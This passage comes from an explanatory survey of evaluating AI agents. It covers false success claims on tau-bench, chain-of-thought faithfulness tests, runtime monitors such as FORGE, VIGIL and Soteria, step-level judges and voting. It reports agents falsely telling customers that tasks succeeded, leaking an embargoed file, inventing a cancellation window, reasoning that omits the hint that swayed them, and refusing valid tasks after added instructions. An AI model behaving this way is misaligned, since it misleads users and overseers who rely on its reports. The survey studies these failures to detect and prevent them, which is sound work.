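| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 20% |

The 616 false successes make up about 6% of all runs, but the rate among failed runs matters more to someone who has to find the failures. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failed runs and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. A person checked 200 of the labels based on these phrases and found that 91.5% were correct.

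The labels are a less reliable guide to whether each claim was false. An agent may correctly say that it processed a refund but fail the task because it did not change an address. The program would count this as a false success if the last message contained the right phrase. A wrong answer key would also cause a true claim to be labelled false.

In the telecom tasks, the customer can also operate the phone and see whether the repair worked. Advani suggests that this independent check may explain the low rate, but doesn't claim to have shown it, because telecom is the only domain with such a check and contains just 15 false successes.

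Advani also studied AppWorld, a set of tasks in apps for email, payments and music, where agents record either "success" or "fail" in a database. In 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with such a record, the agent had recorded "success". This figure excludes runs that recorded nothing and two kinds of agent that always report success when they finish. The result is mainly of historical interest, because the models include GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o.

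### Can a reader detect false success?

Advani asked five LLM judges to tell false successes from real ones in τ²-bench. Each judge's score was its AUROC, the chance that it rates a false success as more suspicious than a real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and no judge scored above 0.64. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help.

The judges seem to have relied on confident wording. They rated failed runs with a claim of success as much more complete than failed runs with an admission of failure. The best result came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Advani removed the agent's last message. None of the five judges is newer than 2025.

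A much simpler program did better. It counts words and pairs of words in the text and learns from labelled runs which words and pairs tend to accompany false success. Its AUROC was 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen in training. It takes about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a judge.

Advani reports a more dramatic comparison as well. When each method flags the most suspicious 10% of runs, the program catches 72% of the false successes and the best judge catches 13%. But the two figures appear to come from samples with very different shares of false successes. The share follows from the reported numbers:

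share of false successes = share flagged × precision / share caught

Precision, the share of flagged runs that are false successes, was 50% for the program and 58% for the judge. This implies that false successes made up about 7% of all runs in the program's sample and 45% in the judge's. If 45% of runs are false successes, a judge that flags only 10% of runs can catch at most about 22% of the false successes, even if every flag is correct. The AUROC scores don't depend on the share of false successes, so they are the fairer comparison, and they still clearly favour the program.

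The program detects language that accompanied failure in past runs, without checking whether the refund went through. That language differs between settings. When Advani trained the program on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting, one version's AUROC rose to between 0.79 and 0.83. Half of the runs the program flags are false alarms, so it can help a person decide which runs to read first but shouldn't reverse payments by itself. Looking up a refund in the database directly tests a claim that it went through.

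### When a tool's verdict proves less than the agent thinks

Looking something up doesn't help if the agent misunderstands the result. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a health-data task in which the agent had to match peaks in a user's heart rate with GPS records and symptom notes. Two GPS entries within ten minutes of each other put the user in places about 7 km apart, which is too far to travel on foot in that time. The agent should have reported a problem with the data.

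The agent also had a tool called "verify_wellness_evidence", which compares only the times of the records. Gemini 3 Flash called it, received a positive result and reported that the timestamps were "verified and are in full alignment". This was true, but the agent treated it as proof that the data as a whole were sound, even though the tool had not tested whether the locations were possible. None of the tested models questioned the locations, and some explained them away by suggesting that the user was "likely in transit".

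That explanation is possible, because 7 km in ten minutes is 42 km/h, an ordinary speed for a car, but no record showed that the user was in one. An agent could have mentioned the possibility and said that the locations remained unverified. The mistake was presenting a guess, or a check of something else, as a verified finding.

AgentAbstain can also test whether what an agent observes influences its decisions, because it consists of 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail. The agent should act in one version and stop in the other, where it has a reason not to proceed, such as a conflict between two records. It gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. On pairs with conflicting evidence, the 17 models averaged 28%, and the best, Claude Opus 4.7, reached 40%. Most failures came from acting despite the conflict.

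An agent may fail this way because it never saw the conflict, or because it saw the conflict and carried on. Liu, Zhang and colleagues examined all the runs in which the reason to stop appeared only in a tool result. In 74% of the failures, the agent had received that result before it acted or delivered its report, but the result did not change what it did. In 23% it never obtained the result, and in 3% it acted too soon.

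Additional instructions help some models but not others. The researchers told agents to check that tool results didn't contradict the request, and never to present unverified results as complete. Gemini 3 Flash's score for all pairs rose from 40.1% to 62.9%. Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 59.1% to 51.2% because it began to refuse many tasks it should have done.

### Does the written reasoning give the real reason?

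Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this reasoning is a claim about what influenced the decision, and it may be wrong. For example, a refund agent might write "the warehouse record shows that the parcel arrived, so I can pay" even if the record did not affect its decision.

Researchers test such claims by asking the model a multiple-choice question, recording its answer, and then asking again with a hint added, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the model switches to C far more often than chance would explain, the hint must be influencing it. The researchers then read the reasoning behind the switched answers and count how often it mentions using the hint.

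Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. So when a model's written reasoning leaves out a possible reason, that is weak evidence that the reason played no part.

Written reasoning is still useful, but it is more informative about hard steps than easy ones. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down. Later in 2025, METR used clues that the model had to work through in writing before they helped, and its use of them was nearly always evident in the reasoning. Many important decisions in customer service are easy in this sense, since an agent can, for example, give in to an insistent customer without a long calculation.

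A model can also mention evidence that has no effect on its decision. In another AgentAbstain task, GPT-5.4 noted that a file was confidential and under embargo, then wrote an analysis that disclosed its contents. An evaluator who searched the text for a mention of the warning would wrongly conclude that the agent had taken it into account.

An agent's reasoning can still show that it lacked grounds for a claim. Advani read the reasoning of Qwen3-Max-Thinking, the model with the most false successes in τ²-bench. The model tended to argue that the requested action should have worked and then told the customer that it had, without checking the records. The reasoning may accurately describe how the model reached its conclusion, but it justifies the claim poorly. It is still useful as evidence that the agent didn't verify the claim.

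Models differ in monitorability, which is how well someone can tell from a model's written reasoning what it is doing and why. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. Someone investigating one of Astra's decisions should therefore rely less on its explanations and more on its tool calls, their results and whether it decides differently when the evidence changes.

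## How can a wrong step be stopped before it takes effect?

Most of the checks described so far happen after a run ends, when any wrong refund has already been paid. A runtime monitor is a program that checks each proposed action against stated rules before the harness carries it out. It can stop a wrong refund only if someone has written a rule that the refund breaks.

### The monitor's cycle

Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, describe the monitor as a cycle. When the agent proposes a tool call t in state s, the monitor holds the call back and works out the state that it would produce:

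s′ = Δ(s, t)

Here Δ is the transition function. The monitor checks s′ against the rules. If s′ is allowed, the tool runs and s′ becomes the current state. Otherwise the monitor discards s′, leaves the real state unchanged, and returns the reason so the agent can try something else.

Suppose the shop in the refund example adds a monitor whose only rule is to block a refund unless the order's parcel is recorded as received. In Run C, the customer has returned her kettle, but the agent refunds her lamp.

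| Step in Run C | What the monitor does |
|---|---|
| 2: opens the lamp order | Allows it, because the rule doesn't cover reading |
| 4: skips the warehouse check and tells the customer that her return has arrived | Nothing, because the rule doesn't cover messages |
| 5–6: drafts a $90 refund, which the reviewing agent approves | Nothing, because no money moves |
| 7: calls the refund tool for the lamp | Blocks the call, because the warehouse has no parcel for the lamp |

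The rule stops the payment but doesn't detect the mistake at step 2 that led to it. If the monitor reports that no parcel has arrived for the lamp, the agent may look at the customer's other order and refund the kettle, or it may wrongly tell her that she isn't due a refund.

The rule also works partly by luck, since the monitor would have let the agent refund the wrong item if the customer had returned the lamp as well. And it allows Run B, where the kettle had arrived but the agent never checked.

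### Three kinds of rule

A rule can set conditions on a single call, on the order of calls, or on where a value came from. The table shows one rule of each kind applied to the two faulty runs.

| Condition on | Rule for the shop | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | The warehouse must have recorded this order's parcel as received | Allowed | Blocked |
| Order of calls | Before the refund, the agent must have looked up this order's parcel and found that it was received | Blocked | Blocked |
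| Origin of a value | The refund amount must come from this order's record | Allowed | Allowed |

In programming, a precondition must be true before a function is called, and a postcondition must be true afterwards. A refund tool's preconditions might be that the amount is positive and the payment method is valid, and its postcondition might be that it has returned a confirmation number.

Rules about the order of steps are common in customer service. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must authenticate a customer before retrieving her order. In the shop, the rule about the order of steps would block the refund in Run B. The agent could then look up the parcel, find that it had arrived and try the refund again. Run B would then match Run A, except for a few more steps.

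The rule about the amount catches neither run, because both agents took the price from the order they refunded. It would catch an agent that refunded the kettle at a price it had made up.

### How three systems express the rules

FORGE, the monitor that Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) present in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, records a run as a graph. Each message, tool call and result is a point, and arrows connect it to the later events that may depend on it. The rules are in Datalog, a language originally developed for querying databases. The shop's rule about order could look like this:

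`Deny(a) :- Refund(a), not ParcelChecked(a).`

This means "deny action a if it is a refund and the parcel hasn't been checked". Further rules would define what counts as a check. FORGE blocks a call if one rule allows it and another denies it.

FORGE's rules can follow arrows from one agent to another. Palumbo and colleagues tested this on a group of agents that study drug side effects and need a supervisor's approval before they read official drug labels. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unapproved requests in 15 runs. With it, they made none and still answered correctly all 15 times. A similar rule could also have blocked decisions that bypassed the reviewer in *EAIR*'s company workflow.

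FORGE can't determine which earlier messages influenced the model, so it links each new message to everything in the conversation history. A rule can therefore check whether the agent had the warehouse record before it paid, but not whether the record affected its decision.

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) enforces the written instructions that come with "skills", packages of guidance and scripts for particular kinds of task. Ordinary software first records each call's action, named arguments and output, and whether the call succeeded. A language model then translates the instructions into formal rules, using only actions, argument names and values that appear in this record. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true, checks the recorded facts against a rule. If they contradict each other, the run breaks the rule, and the solver identifies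 the call responsible.

In one run, an agent had to find moving objects in a dashcam video. It estimated how the camera had moved and used the estimate to separate moving objects from the background. The rules required the agent to validate any intermediate result before using it, but it validated only the final output. VIGIL writes this rule as "using x requires an earlier validation of x", so validating a different file doesn't satisfy it.

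Soteria, described by He, Desai and colleagues (2026) in *SOTERIA*, starts before the agent has called any tools. The model writes a plan with steps and branches, such as "if the booking is at most 24 hours old, cancel it". A proof program called Dafny then checks that every call meets its preconditions, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the rules. One airline rule is:

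for every cancellation c, there is an earlier call c′ that checked the same reservation and found that none of its flights had been flown

He et al. give an example of a plan that looks up a booking, checks its age and cancels it, but never checks whether the customer has already flown. Dafny rejects this plan and the model has to repair it. The model gets up to eight retries, after which the agent proceeds with the best plan it has. A monitor then checks every real call, because the plan may be only partly verified and the agent may depart from it.

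Checking a plan in advance helps enforce rules about what an agent must do after an action. One of Soteria's rules requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. When the agent proposes the write, a monitor can't yet check whether the read will follow, but Dafny can reject a plan that leaves out the read.

Soteria also requires a refund amount to come from looking up the reservation. In the plan check, each value has a label naming the tool that supplied it, but not the particular call. A plan that looks up two reservations could therefore refund one at the other's price and still pass. Also requiring the refund to equal the price of the reservation being refunded would prevent this.

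### What the measurements show

| System | Test | Main result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE | τ²-bench airline and retail, three models | Airline success rose by 6.8 points, to 81.5%, and retail success by 1.1 points, to 87.4% | Less than 7% more time and 4% more money per run |
| VIGIL | 152 recorded runs, of which 72 broke a rule | Caught 69 of the 72 and wrongly flagged 8 of the other 80 | 0.27 seconds to check a run, or 4.38 including translation of the rules |
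| Soteria | 207 tasks from three benchmarks, four models | No violations of its rules, and success about 5 to 44 points above the best alternative | Hours of rule-writing per benchmark; $0.80 instead of $0.32 per airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 |

Only FORGE and Soteria were tested on whether agents still finish their tasks, so these results aren't directly comparable. FORGE helped GPT-5.2 most, raising its success rate on airline tasks from 63.0% to 77.5%. Claude Opus 4.5's rate rose from 78.5% to 86.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell slightly, from 82.5% to 81.0%. Gemini's chance of passing all four attempts at a task fell further, from 76% to 68%.

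Most of FORGE's gain came from the 33 combinations of model and airline task, out of 150, in which it blocked something. Success in those combinations rose by an average of 31.1 percentage points, which is good evidence that agents can often recover from a block.

VIGIL's test doesn't show whether an agent would recover. Nearly half the runs in its sample also broke a rule. If only 5% had, the same error rates would have made about two in three alerts false. In a separate test on skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks, VIGIL raised 44 alerts in 216 runs, 34 of them for real violations. In one violation, the instructions required the agent to stop if a command-line program was older than version 0.292.0. The agent went ahead even though its check hadn't confirmed the version.

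Soteria achieves perfect compliance by design, because its monitor enforces the same rules the researchers used to count violations. The researchers also corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results. The perfect compliance therefore shows that the monitor works as intended, but does not establish that the rules cover the whole policy.

The gain in success also needs careful interpretation, because He and colleagues count a task as a success only if the agent completes it without breaking a rule, which favours the system that enforces those rules. On Toolathlon, Claude Opus 4.6 without any guardrail completed 30.2% of the tasks, but only 11.6% of the tasks without a violation. With Soteria, it completed 18.6%.

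Opus 4.6 completed 53.5% of retail tasks without a guardrail and 90.4% with Soteria. In FORGE's tests, the older Opus 4.5 completed 88.4% of the retail tasks with no monitor. The studies used different settings, and He and colleagues set reasoning effort to "low" where they could. Much of Soteria's gain may therefore come from helping a model that was performing below its full ability.

He and colleagues also added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks. With verified plans but no monitor, GPT-5.4-mini still committed 12 violations and Gemini 3 Flash committed 22. Adding the monitor eliminated all of them. Gemini completed 62% of the tasks either way, but the share it completed without a violation rose from 38% to 62%. The monitor is therefore essential for compliance, but there is much weaker evidence that proving the plan correct helps.

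### When simple checks raise task success

A monitor can be ordinary code, without a proof program or a graph. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, wrote four short checks of this kind for τ²-bench's airline tasks. Each check reads the proposed call and the database, then allows the call or rejects it with a reason.

| Model and test | Success without checks | Success with checks |
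|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 5 runs per task | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, 15 new runs per task | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.2, 5 runs per task | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The checks help because the airline's tools carry out requests that the policy forbids. The cancellation tool, for example, cancels any existing reservation. In 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures, the final database was wrong but no tool had returned an error, so the agent had no sign that anything had gone wrong. Blocking the call keeps the database intact and alerts the agent to the problem.

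In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy doesn't allow. The agents passed at most 1 of 16 runs without the check and all 16 with it, because the check relies on the database instead of the customer's word.

Some of the improvement may not reflect better service. *Veritas* found that 24 of the airline tasks need no change to the database. On these tasks, blocking a wrong change can be enough for the agent to pass, even if it then gives up without explaining anything to the customer.

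GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, so the result for GPT-5.2 matters more, but it is less certain. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points, and Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat the test. FORGE's gain of 14.5 points with GPT-5.2 on airline tasks makes the result more credible.

The checks differed greatly in quality. To find wrong blocks, the researchers looked for blocked calls that the reference solution also makes.

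| Check | Calls blocked | Wrong blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel only eligible reservations | 161 | 0 |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 20 |
| Follow the baggage allowance | 42 | 40 |
| Never change the number of passengers | 9 | 0 |

Reddy and colleagues attribute almost all the improvement to the cancellation check, but their own test only weakly supports this. Removing that check from a set of five lowered success by 2 points, far less than the 12-point gain. Removing any of the other four raised success by 3 to 6 points. The drop may have been small because other checks blocked some of the same calls, or the results may vary too much between runs to show the cancellation check's effect.

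In retail, most of the tools already refuse forbidden requests, so there was little left to prevent, which also fits FORGE's small gain there. A set of retail checks lowered success on eight tasks from 62.5 to 57.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers trace most of the drop to a bug that blocked corrected calls the tools would have accepted. A company that controls its own tools can build the rule into the tool, which protects every agent that uses it.

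Correctly blocking a step doesn't always make the task succeed either. On one airline task, GPT-4o mini kept getting the same rejection and failed all five runs. With GPT-5.2, success was lower than before on three tasks where the checks blocked a step.

Reddy and colleagues didn't test whether repeating the rules more forcefully in the agent's instructions would work as well, or whether the gain came from the block itself or from the explanation sent with it. They also wrote the checks from the policy and tested them on the same 50 tasks they had been working with, so the gain could be smaller on new tasks.

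### When the tool's reply is wrong

A monitor that checks a call before it runs relies on the tool working as intended. Suppose the agent refunds the kettle correctly, but the connection times out after the payment has gone through. The agent receives an error and tries again, so the customer is paid $80 in total. The rule about the parcel allows both payments. A rule against refunding an order twice would stop the second only if the order's record already showed the first.

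Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, describe four ways in which a tool's reply and its effect can differ:

- The tool acts, but its reply never reaches the agent.
- The change takes time to appear, so an immediate check shows the old state.
- The tool makes only part of the change.
- Another process has altered the record since the agent last read it.

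One proposed remedy is a wrapper, a layer of software around each tool. After an unclear reply, the wrapper reads the state and checks whether the call's postcondition holds. If it does, the wrapper reports success. If it doesn't, the wrapper repeats the call, and if the state is unclear, it waits and checks again. Every attempt at the same action uses the same identifier, called an idempotency key, so a service that supports such keys will perform the action only once.

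The researchers tested this in a simulator with artificial faults. In one task, an agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. At the highest fault level, where 35% of calls timed out after the tool had received them, the wrapper raised success from 64% to 100% and cut the share of runs with duplicate actions from 72% to 20%. There were only 25 runs of each kind. The comparison also favoured the wrapper, because the ordinary agent was told to retry without checking and not to use idempotency keys.

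All the runs with the wrapper counted as successes, even though a fifth of them contained duplicates. Like any other endpoint score, the success rate can be high despite errors along the way. In a second task, recording an invoice, the ordinary agent succeeded in 96% of runs at the highest fault level but duplicated an action in 76%.

A separate test compared checking with retrying at a medium fault level.

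| After an unclear reply | Success | Runs with duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without checking | about 58% | about 42% |
| Check, but never retry | about 80% | 20% |
| Check, then retry if needed | about 72% | about 28% |

The improvement came from checking, and retrying after the check brought no further gain. One possible reason is delayed updates. If the record still shows the old state, the action wrongly appears to have failed, and the wrapper repeats it. For payments, handing an unclear case to a person may be safer than retrying.

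The published procedure also accepts a reply of "success" without checking the state. It can correct a false report of failure, but it misses cases where a tool returns "success" after making only part of a change. Catching these would require checking the state after every important call.

### What the rules leave out

Someone has to write the rules, and small mistakes in them can have large effects. One set of instructions for VIGIL restricted "bulk" changes to a calendar. The language model left out the word "bulk" when translating them, so VIGIL flagged the agent for moving a single appointment. He et al. needed 24 formulas for the airline policy and 33 for retail, and had to check clause by clause that the formulas covered each policy.

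A monitor can enforce rules only on events it observes. VIGIL missed a violation when a script created an archive and deleted the original file without the integrity check that the rules required in between, because it recorded the whole script as a single call. Similarly, a monitor that checks only database changes would not have stopped Kimi from inventing a 48-hour cancellation window in a message. FORGE can intercept messages too, but someone would still have to write a rule that recognises false statements.

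Some rules depend on facts that aren't certain. Solko-Breslin and colleagues give an example in which a user shares unpublished revenue figures and asks for a press release. The agent tries to send the text to an outside service, which the rules forbid if any of the user's messages contains confidential information. A classifier estimates a 45% chance that one message is confidential and a 25% chance that another is. A monitor that treats any message below 50% as safe would allow the call. But the chance that at least one message is confidential could be as high as 70%, depending on how the two are related. The researchers' method uses this upper limit, so it would block the call. It will also block some harmless calls.

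Written rules leave out many norms that people follow. Barke and Murali point out that an agent can obey a rule about reading and answering emails and still leak a password between the two steps, because the rule doesn't mention passwords. One answer is to allow only actions on an approved list, but such lists tend to leave out legitimate actions. In VIGIL's test, a monitor called Progent worked this way and flagged 47 of the 80 runs that had broken no rule.

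The right tradeoff between wrong blocks and missed violations depends on the action. If one of Reddy and colleagues' checks crashes, the call goes through, so a bug in the check doesn't stop legitimate work. This may be sensible for a seat change, but a shop would probably prefer to hold a large refund until a person has reviewed it.

A step can also satisfy every rule and still be a poor choice. Suppose the customer wants to return her kettle only because its lid is missing. The agent has checked that the parcel has arrived and the amount is right, so the monitor allows the refund. A replacement lid might have suited her better, but the agent never asked. Developers can use an LLM judge to evaluate such choices.

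## Can a model judge the steps that fixed rules cannot?

A fixed rule can't determine whether the customer with the missing kettle lid should get a refund or a new lid, because the best step depends on what she wants and what the shop has in stock. A language model can read the conversation and rate each step. The best model judge in a 2026 test agreed with people on about four steps in five. That is accurate enough to help with debugging, but it would raise many false alarms if used to monitor a live agent.

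### Step scores and outcome scores

An outcome reward model gives a whole run one score, which estimates whether the task succeeded. A process reward model scores each step. Either can be a model trained on labelled examples or a general language model given instructions. A process reward model of the second kind is an LLM judge that grades steps. Developers use the scores to train agents and to choose between several attempts at a task.

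An outcome reward model should give Run C a low score because the agent refunded the lamp instead of the kettle. Training the agent on that score would also penalize its sensible first step, listing the customer's orders. A process reward model should give that step a high score and opening the lamp order a low one.

The approach comes from mathematics, and its usual starting point is *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a 2023 paper by Lightman and colleagues. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, credit that paper with the first human labels for steps in mathematical reasoning, about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. They also explain that agents are a harder case because someone solving an equation can go back and correct a mistake, while an agent may already have sent an email or deleted a file. An agent's step can also be reasonable but achieve nothing, as when it opens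 a valid web address and the site is down.

### Two ways to label a step

Fan and colleagues had experts label 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs on four benchmarks, including GAIA and τ²-bench. A step gets +1 if it is correct and helps, 0 if it is reasonable but makes little difference, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. Two experts labelled each run independently. They agreed on 89.1% of the steps and settled the rest by discussion.

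Once a step is wrong, every later step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. In Run C, opening the lamp order gets −1, and so does drafting the $90 refund, even though $90 is the right price for the lamp. Reading the refund policy in between doesn't depend on the mistake, so it can still get +1.

The labels depend on the guidelines as well as the people who apply them. Fan and colleagues' instructions to LLM judges explicitly allow an agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same message, which *Willful Disobedience* counts as a violation.

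Human labels are slow and expensive, so developers can also estimate a step's value by sampling continuations. They restore the run to the point just after the step, let the agent finish it n times and count the successes:

value of the step = successful continuations / n

Labeling a step by sampling continuations from it needs only an endpoint score, but it can reward a bad step when the agent happens to recover later. Suppose an agent opens the wrong order, and from there it notices the mistake and recovers 20% of the time. If a developer samples eight continuations and labels the step good when any of them succeeds, the wrong step gets a good label 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸). Averaging the outcomes is better because it gives the step a value of about 0.2. Comparing this with the value just before the step would show how much the step reduced the chance of success.

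Averaging over continuations doesn't help with Run B, where the agent skipped the warehouse check and the kettle happened to have arrived. Nearly every continuation ends with the right refund, so skipping the check scores as well as making it. A human labeller who knows the policy would give the skipped check −1, but labels based on an endpoint score miss the same errors as the score itself.

The estimate can also be too low. A good step gets a low value if the agent is too weak to finish the task, so the value depends on which agent completes the run. A developer can easily restore a test database but can't take back an email sent to a real customer.

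### How often judges agree with people

Fan and colleagues asked 20 language models to label the same steps. The table shows how often some of them matched the human label and how often they picked the same first wrong step.

| Judge | Step labels matched | First error matched |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5, with reasoning | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
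| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 72.8% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.4% | 42.1% |

The best judge comes close to the 89.1% agreement between experts. Finding the first error is harder, even though a judge also gets credit for correctly reporting that a run has none. On the longest quarter of the runs, accuracy at finding the first error fell by 11 to 22 points.

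Fan and colleagues analysed in detail the mistakes of two judges, Gemini 3 Flash and the Qwen model in the table. Both labelled steps correct too often. They did worst on neutral steps, probably because the value of a search often becomes clear only when the agent does or doesn't use the result.

*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that looks easier. At each of 984 decision points, the judge must choose between a correct action and a plausible wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. Many of the open-source models, and of the process reward models built for mathematics or web browsing, struggled to score above 55%.

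Specialised training helped, but not always on unfamiliar tasks. Li and colleagues trained a small model in three ways. Two versions learned by imitating labelled examples, and they showed relative drops of 20.4% and 13.6% on kinds of task they had not trained on. The third learned by reinforcement learning, with rewards for choosing correctly, and improved on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

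It isn't clear how this version compares with the big commercial models, because Li and colleagues write both that commercial models rank at the top and that their own model beats them. The test also favours two of the commercial models, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, because they helped decide which examples to keep.

### Why most flags can be false

If a run of 20 steps contains one error, a judge that is right 90% of the time on both good and bad steps would flag 0.9 real errors per run on average. It would also wrongly flag 10% of the 19 good steps, or 1.9 steps. Only about a third of its flags (0.9 of 2.8) would be real errors.

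In general, if w is the share of steps that are wrong, r the share of wrong steps that the judge flags and f the share of good steps that it flags, then

share of flags that are real = w × r / (w × r + (1 − w) × f)

Fan and colleagues' human labels give realistic values for w. The table applies the same 90% judge to them.

| Where the judge works | Wrong steps | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
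| The invented 20-step run | 5% | 32% |
| Successful τ²-bench runs | 8% | 44% |
| Failed τ²-bench runs | 48% | 89% |

So the same judge can help a developer who already knows that a run failed but be a nuisance to one who uses it to stop a live agent, because it would raise at least one false alarm in 88% of flawless 20-step runs. The best way to make its flags more trustworthy is to lower f, the share of good steps it flags. If f were 1% and the judge still caught 90% of the bad steps, 83% of its flags in the invented run would be correct.

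### Scoring steps along a graph

A judge may miss an error in a step if it doesn't know where the step's input came from. *AgentEval*, a system described by Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), therefore turns each run into a graph, with arrows from each step to the later steps that use its output. The judge rates each step from 1 to 5 against a rubric for its type, such as planning or choosing a tool. It receives the outputs of earlier steps but not their scores. A step that scores below a threshold, usually 3, counts as a failure, and the graph shows whether any step that fed into it also failed.

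Guo and colleagues tested this on three workflows from one organisation, for customer service, data analysis and document processing. They sampled past queries, and experts who didn't write the paper reviewed 987 steps from 150 runs and rated 195 of them as failures.

| Method | Failing steps found | Good steps wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the final output only | 41% | 8% |
| Judge each step without the graph | 67% | 15% |
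| AgentEval | 89% | 7% |

The paper's main result is that AgentEval finds 2.17 times as many failures as endpoint evaluation, where a failure is a failing step, not a failed run. Endpoint evaluation looks only at the last step, so it can detect an earlier failure only if the final output is visibly wrong. The comparison shows how many failing steps an endpoint score misses, but it doesn't show that endpoint evaluation is a poor measure of whether the task succeeded.

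The gain from 67% to 89% is more interesting because both methods used the same judge and rubrics. Guo and colleagues attribute it to the graph, but the simpler method rated each step in isolation, so some of the gain may come simply from letting the judge see earlier results. A judge that reads the whole trace, like those in Fan and colleagues' test, would have been a useful comparison.

The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. In the paper's table comparing human and machine ratings for all 987 steps, the judge gave a failing score of 1 or 2 to 13 of the 792 steps that people had passed, which is 1.6%. The paper gives the rate as 7% and doesn't explain the difference. In a 20-step run with one error, 74% of AgentEval's flags would mark real errors at the lower rate, but only 40% at the higher one.

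AgentEval found 78 to 83% of the failing steps in runs from τ-bench and SWE-bench. This evidence is weaker because the authors labelled those steps themselves, although two graduate students relabelled 40 of the τ-bench runs with comparable agreement. All the main results use models from 2024, with GPT-4o as the judge.

Eighteen engineers then used AgentEval for four months. It raised 23 alerts that a change had made an agent worse. The paper's summary counts all 23 as regressions, but the engineers classified 8 as genuine, 12 as borderline and 3 as false.

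### Voting on each step

Asking the same model several times and taking the most common answer can correct some errors without a separate judge. If each answer is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2%

Over 20 steps, this raises the chance of making no mistake from about 12% to about 57%.

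The improvement from voting depends on the errors being independent. Suppose the model always gets 16 of the 20 steps right and gets each of the other four right half the time. Its average is still 90%, but a majority of three is also right half the time on those four steps, so the chance of a perfect run is about 6% with or without voting. Voting lowers accuracy on steps the model usually gets wrong, for example from 40% to 35%.

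Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a more efficient rule. They kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance that the right one wins is

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With p = 90% and k = 3, this takes an average of 3.7 answers per step, not many more than the three used in a simple majority vote, but it raises the chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake to 97%. The gain comes from adding votes only on the steps where the answers disagree.

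### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson and colleagues tested their rule on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. They used a fresh call of GPT-4.1 mini for each move. The call received only the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and had to return the next move and the new position. With k = 3, the system completed the puzzle without an error.

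The model made roughly one mistake in 1,000 moves. If errors are independent, the formula gives almost no chance of finishing with no voting, about a 35% chance with a required lead of two votes (k = 2), and a 99.9% chance with a lead of three (k = 3). The chance rises so sharply because each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong answer about 1,000 times less likely to win.

Small steps are essential because each call then contains only the information it needs, so earlier text can't confuse the model. Each step also has one right answer, so the system can count votes by checking for exact matches. A model that gets each move right 90% of the time would get all ten moves right in a single call only 35% of the time, and its wrong answers would rarely match. Because the right move is easy to compute, the researchers could measure the error rate on a sample before paying for the full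 run.

Few of these conditions hold for a refund agent. Two good replies to a customer will rarely use the same words, so a second model would have to decide whether they mean the same thing. The agent also has no complete strategy to follow, and Meyerson and colleagues say they tested whether models can carry out a plan, not devise one. Voting is better suited to a narrower step, such as picking the order number from a message, and it has to happen before the tool runs.

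Even in this simple puzzle, the errors were not fully independent. If they had been, the first two answers should both have been wrong on no more than one or two of the million steps. Both were wrong on many more steps when the researchers accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding those answers reduced the number of shared errors, apparently because they were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

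One step needed 18 votes. Some answers misread which disk was on top of a peg and moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. The two examples in the paper have the same wrong move but different resulting positions, so the system counted them as separate answers. This probably helped the right answer win. If the model had reliably made the same mistake on a step, the whole solution would have failed, and a larger k would have made that failure more certain.

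### Finding a right answer and choosing it

Producing several answers helps only if the agent then picks a good one. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, separate the two:

success rate = coverage × selection

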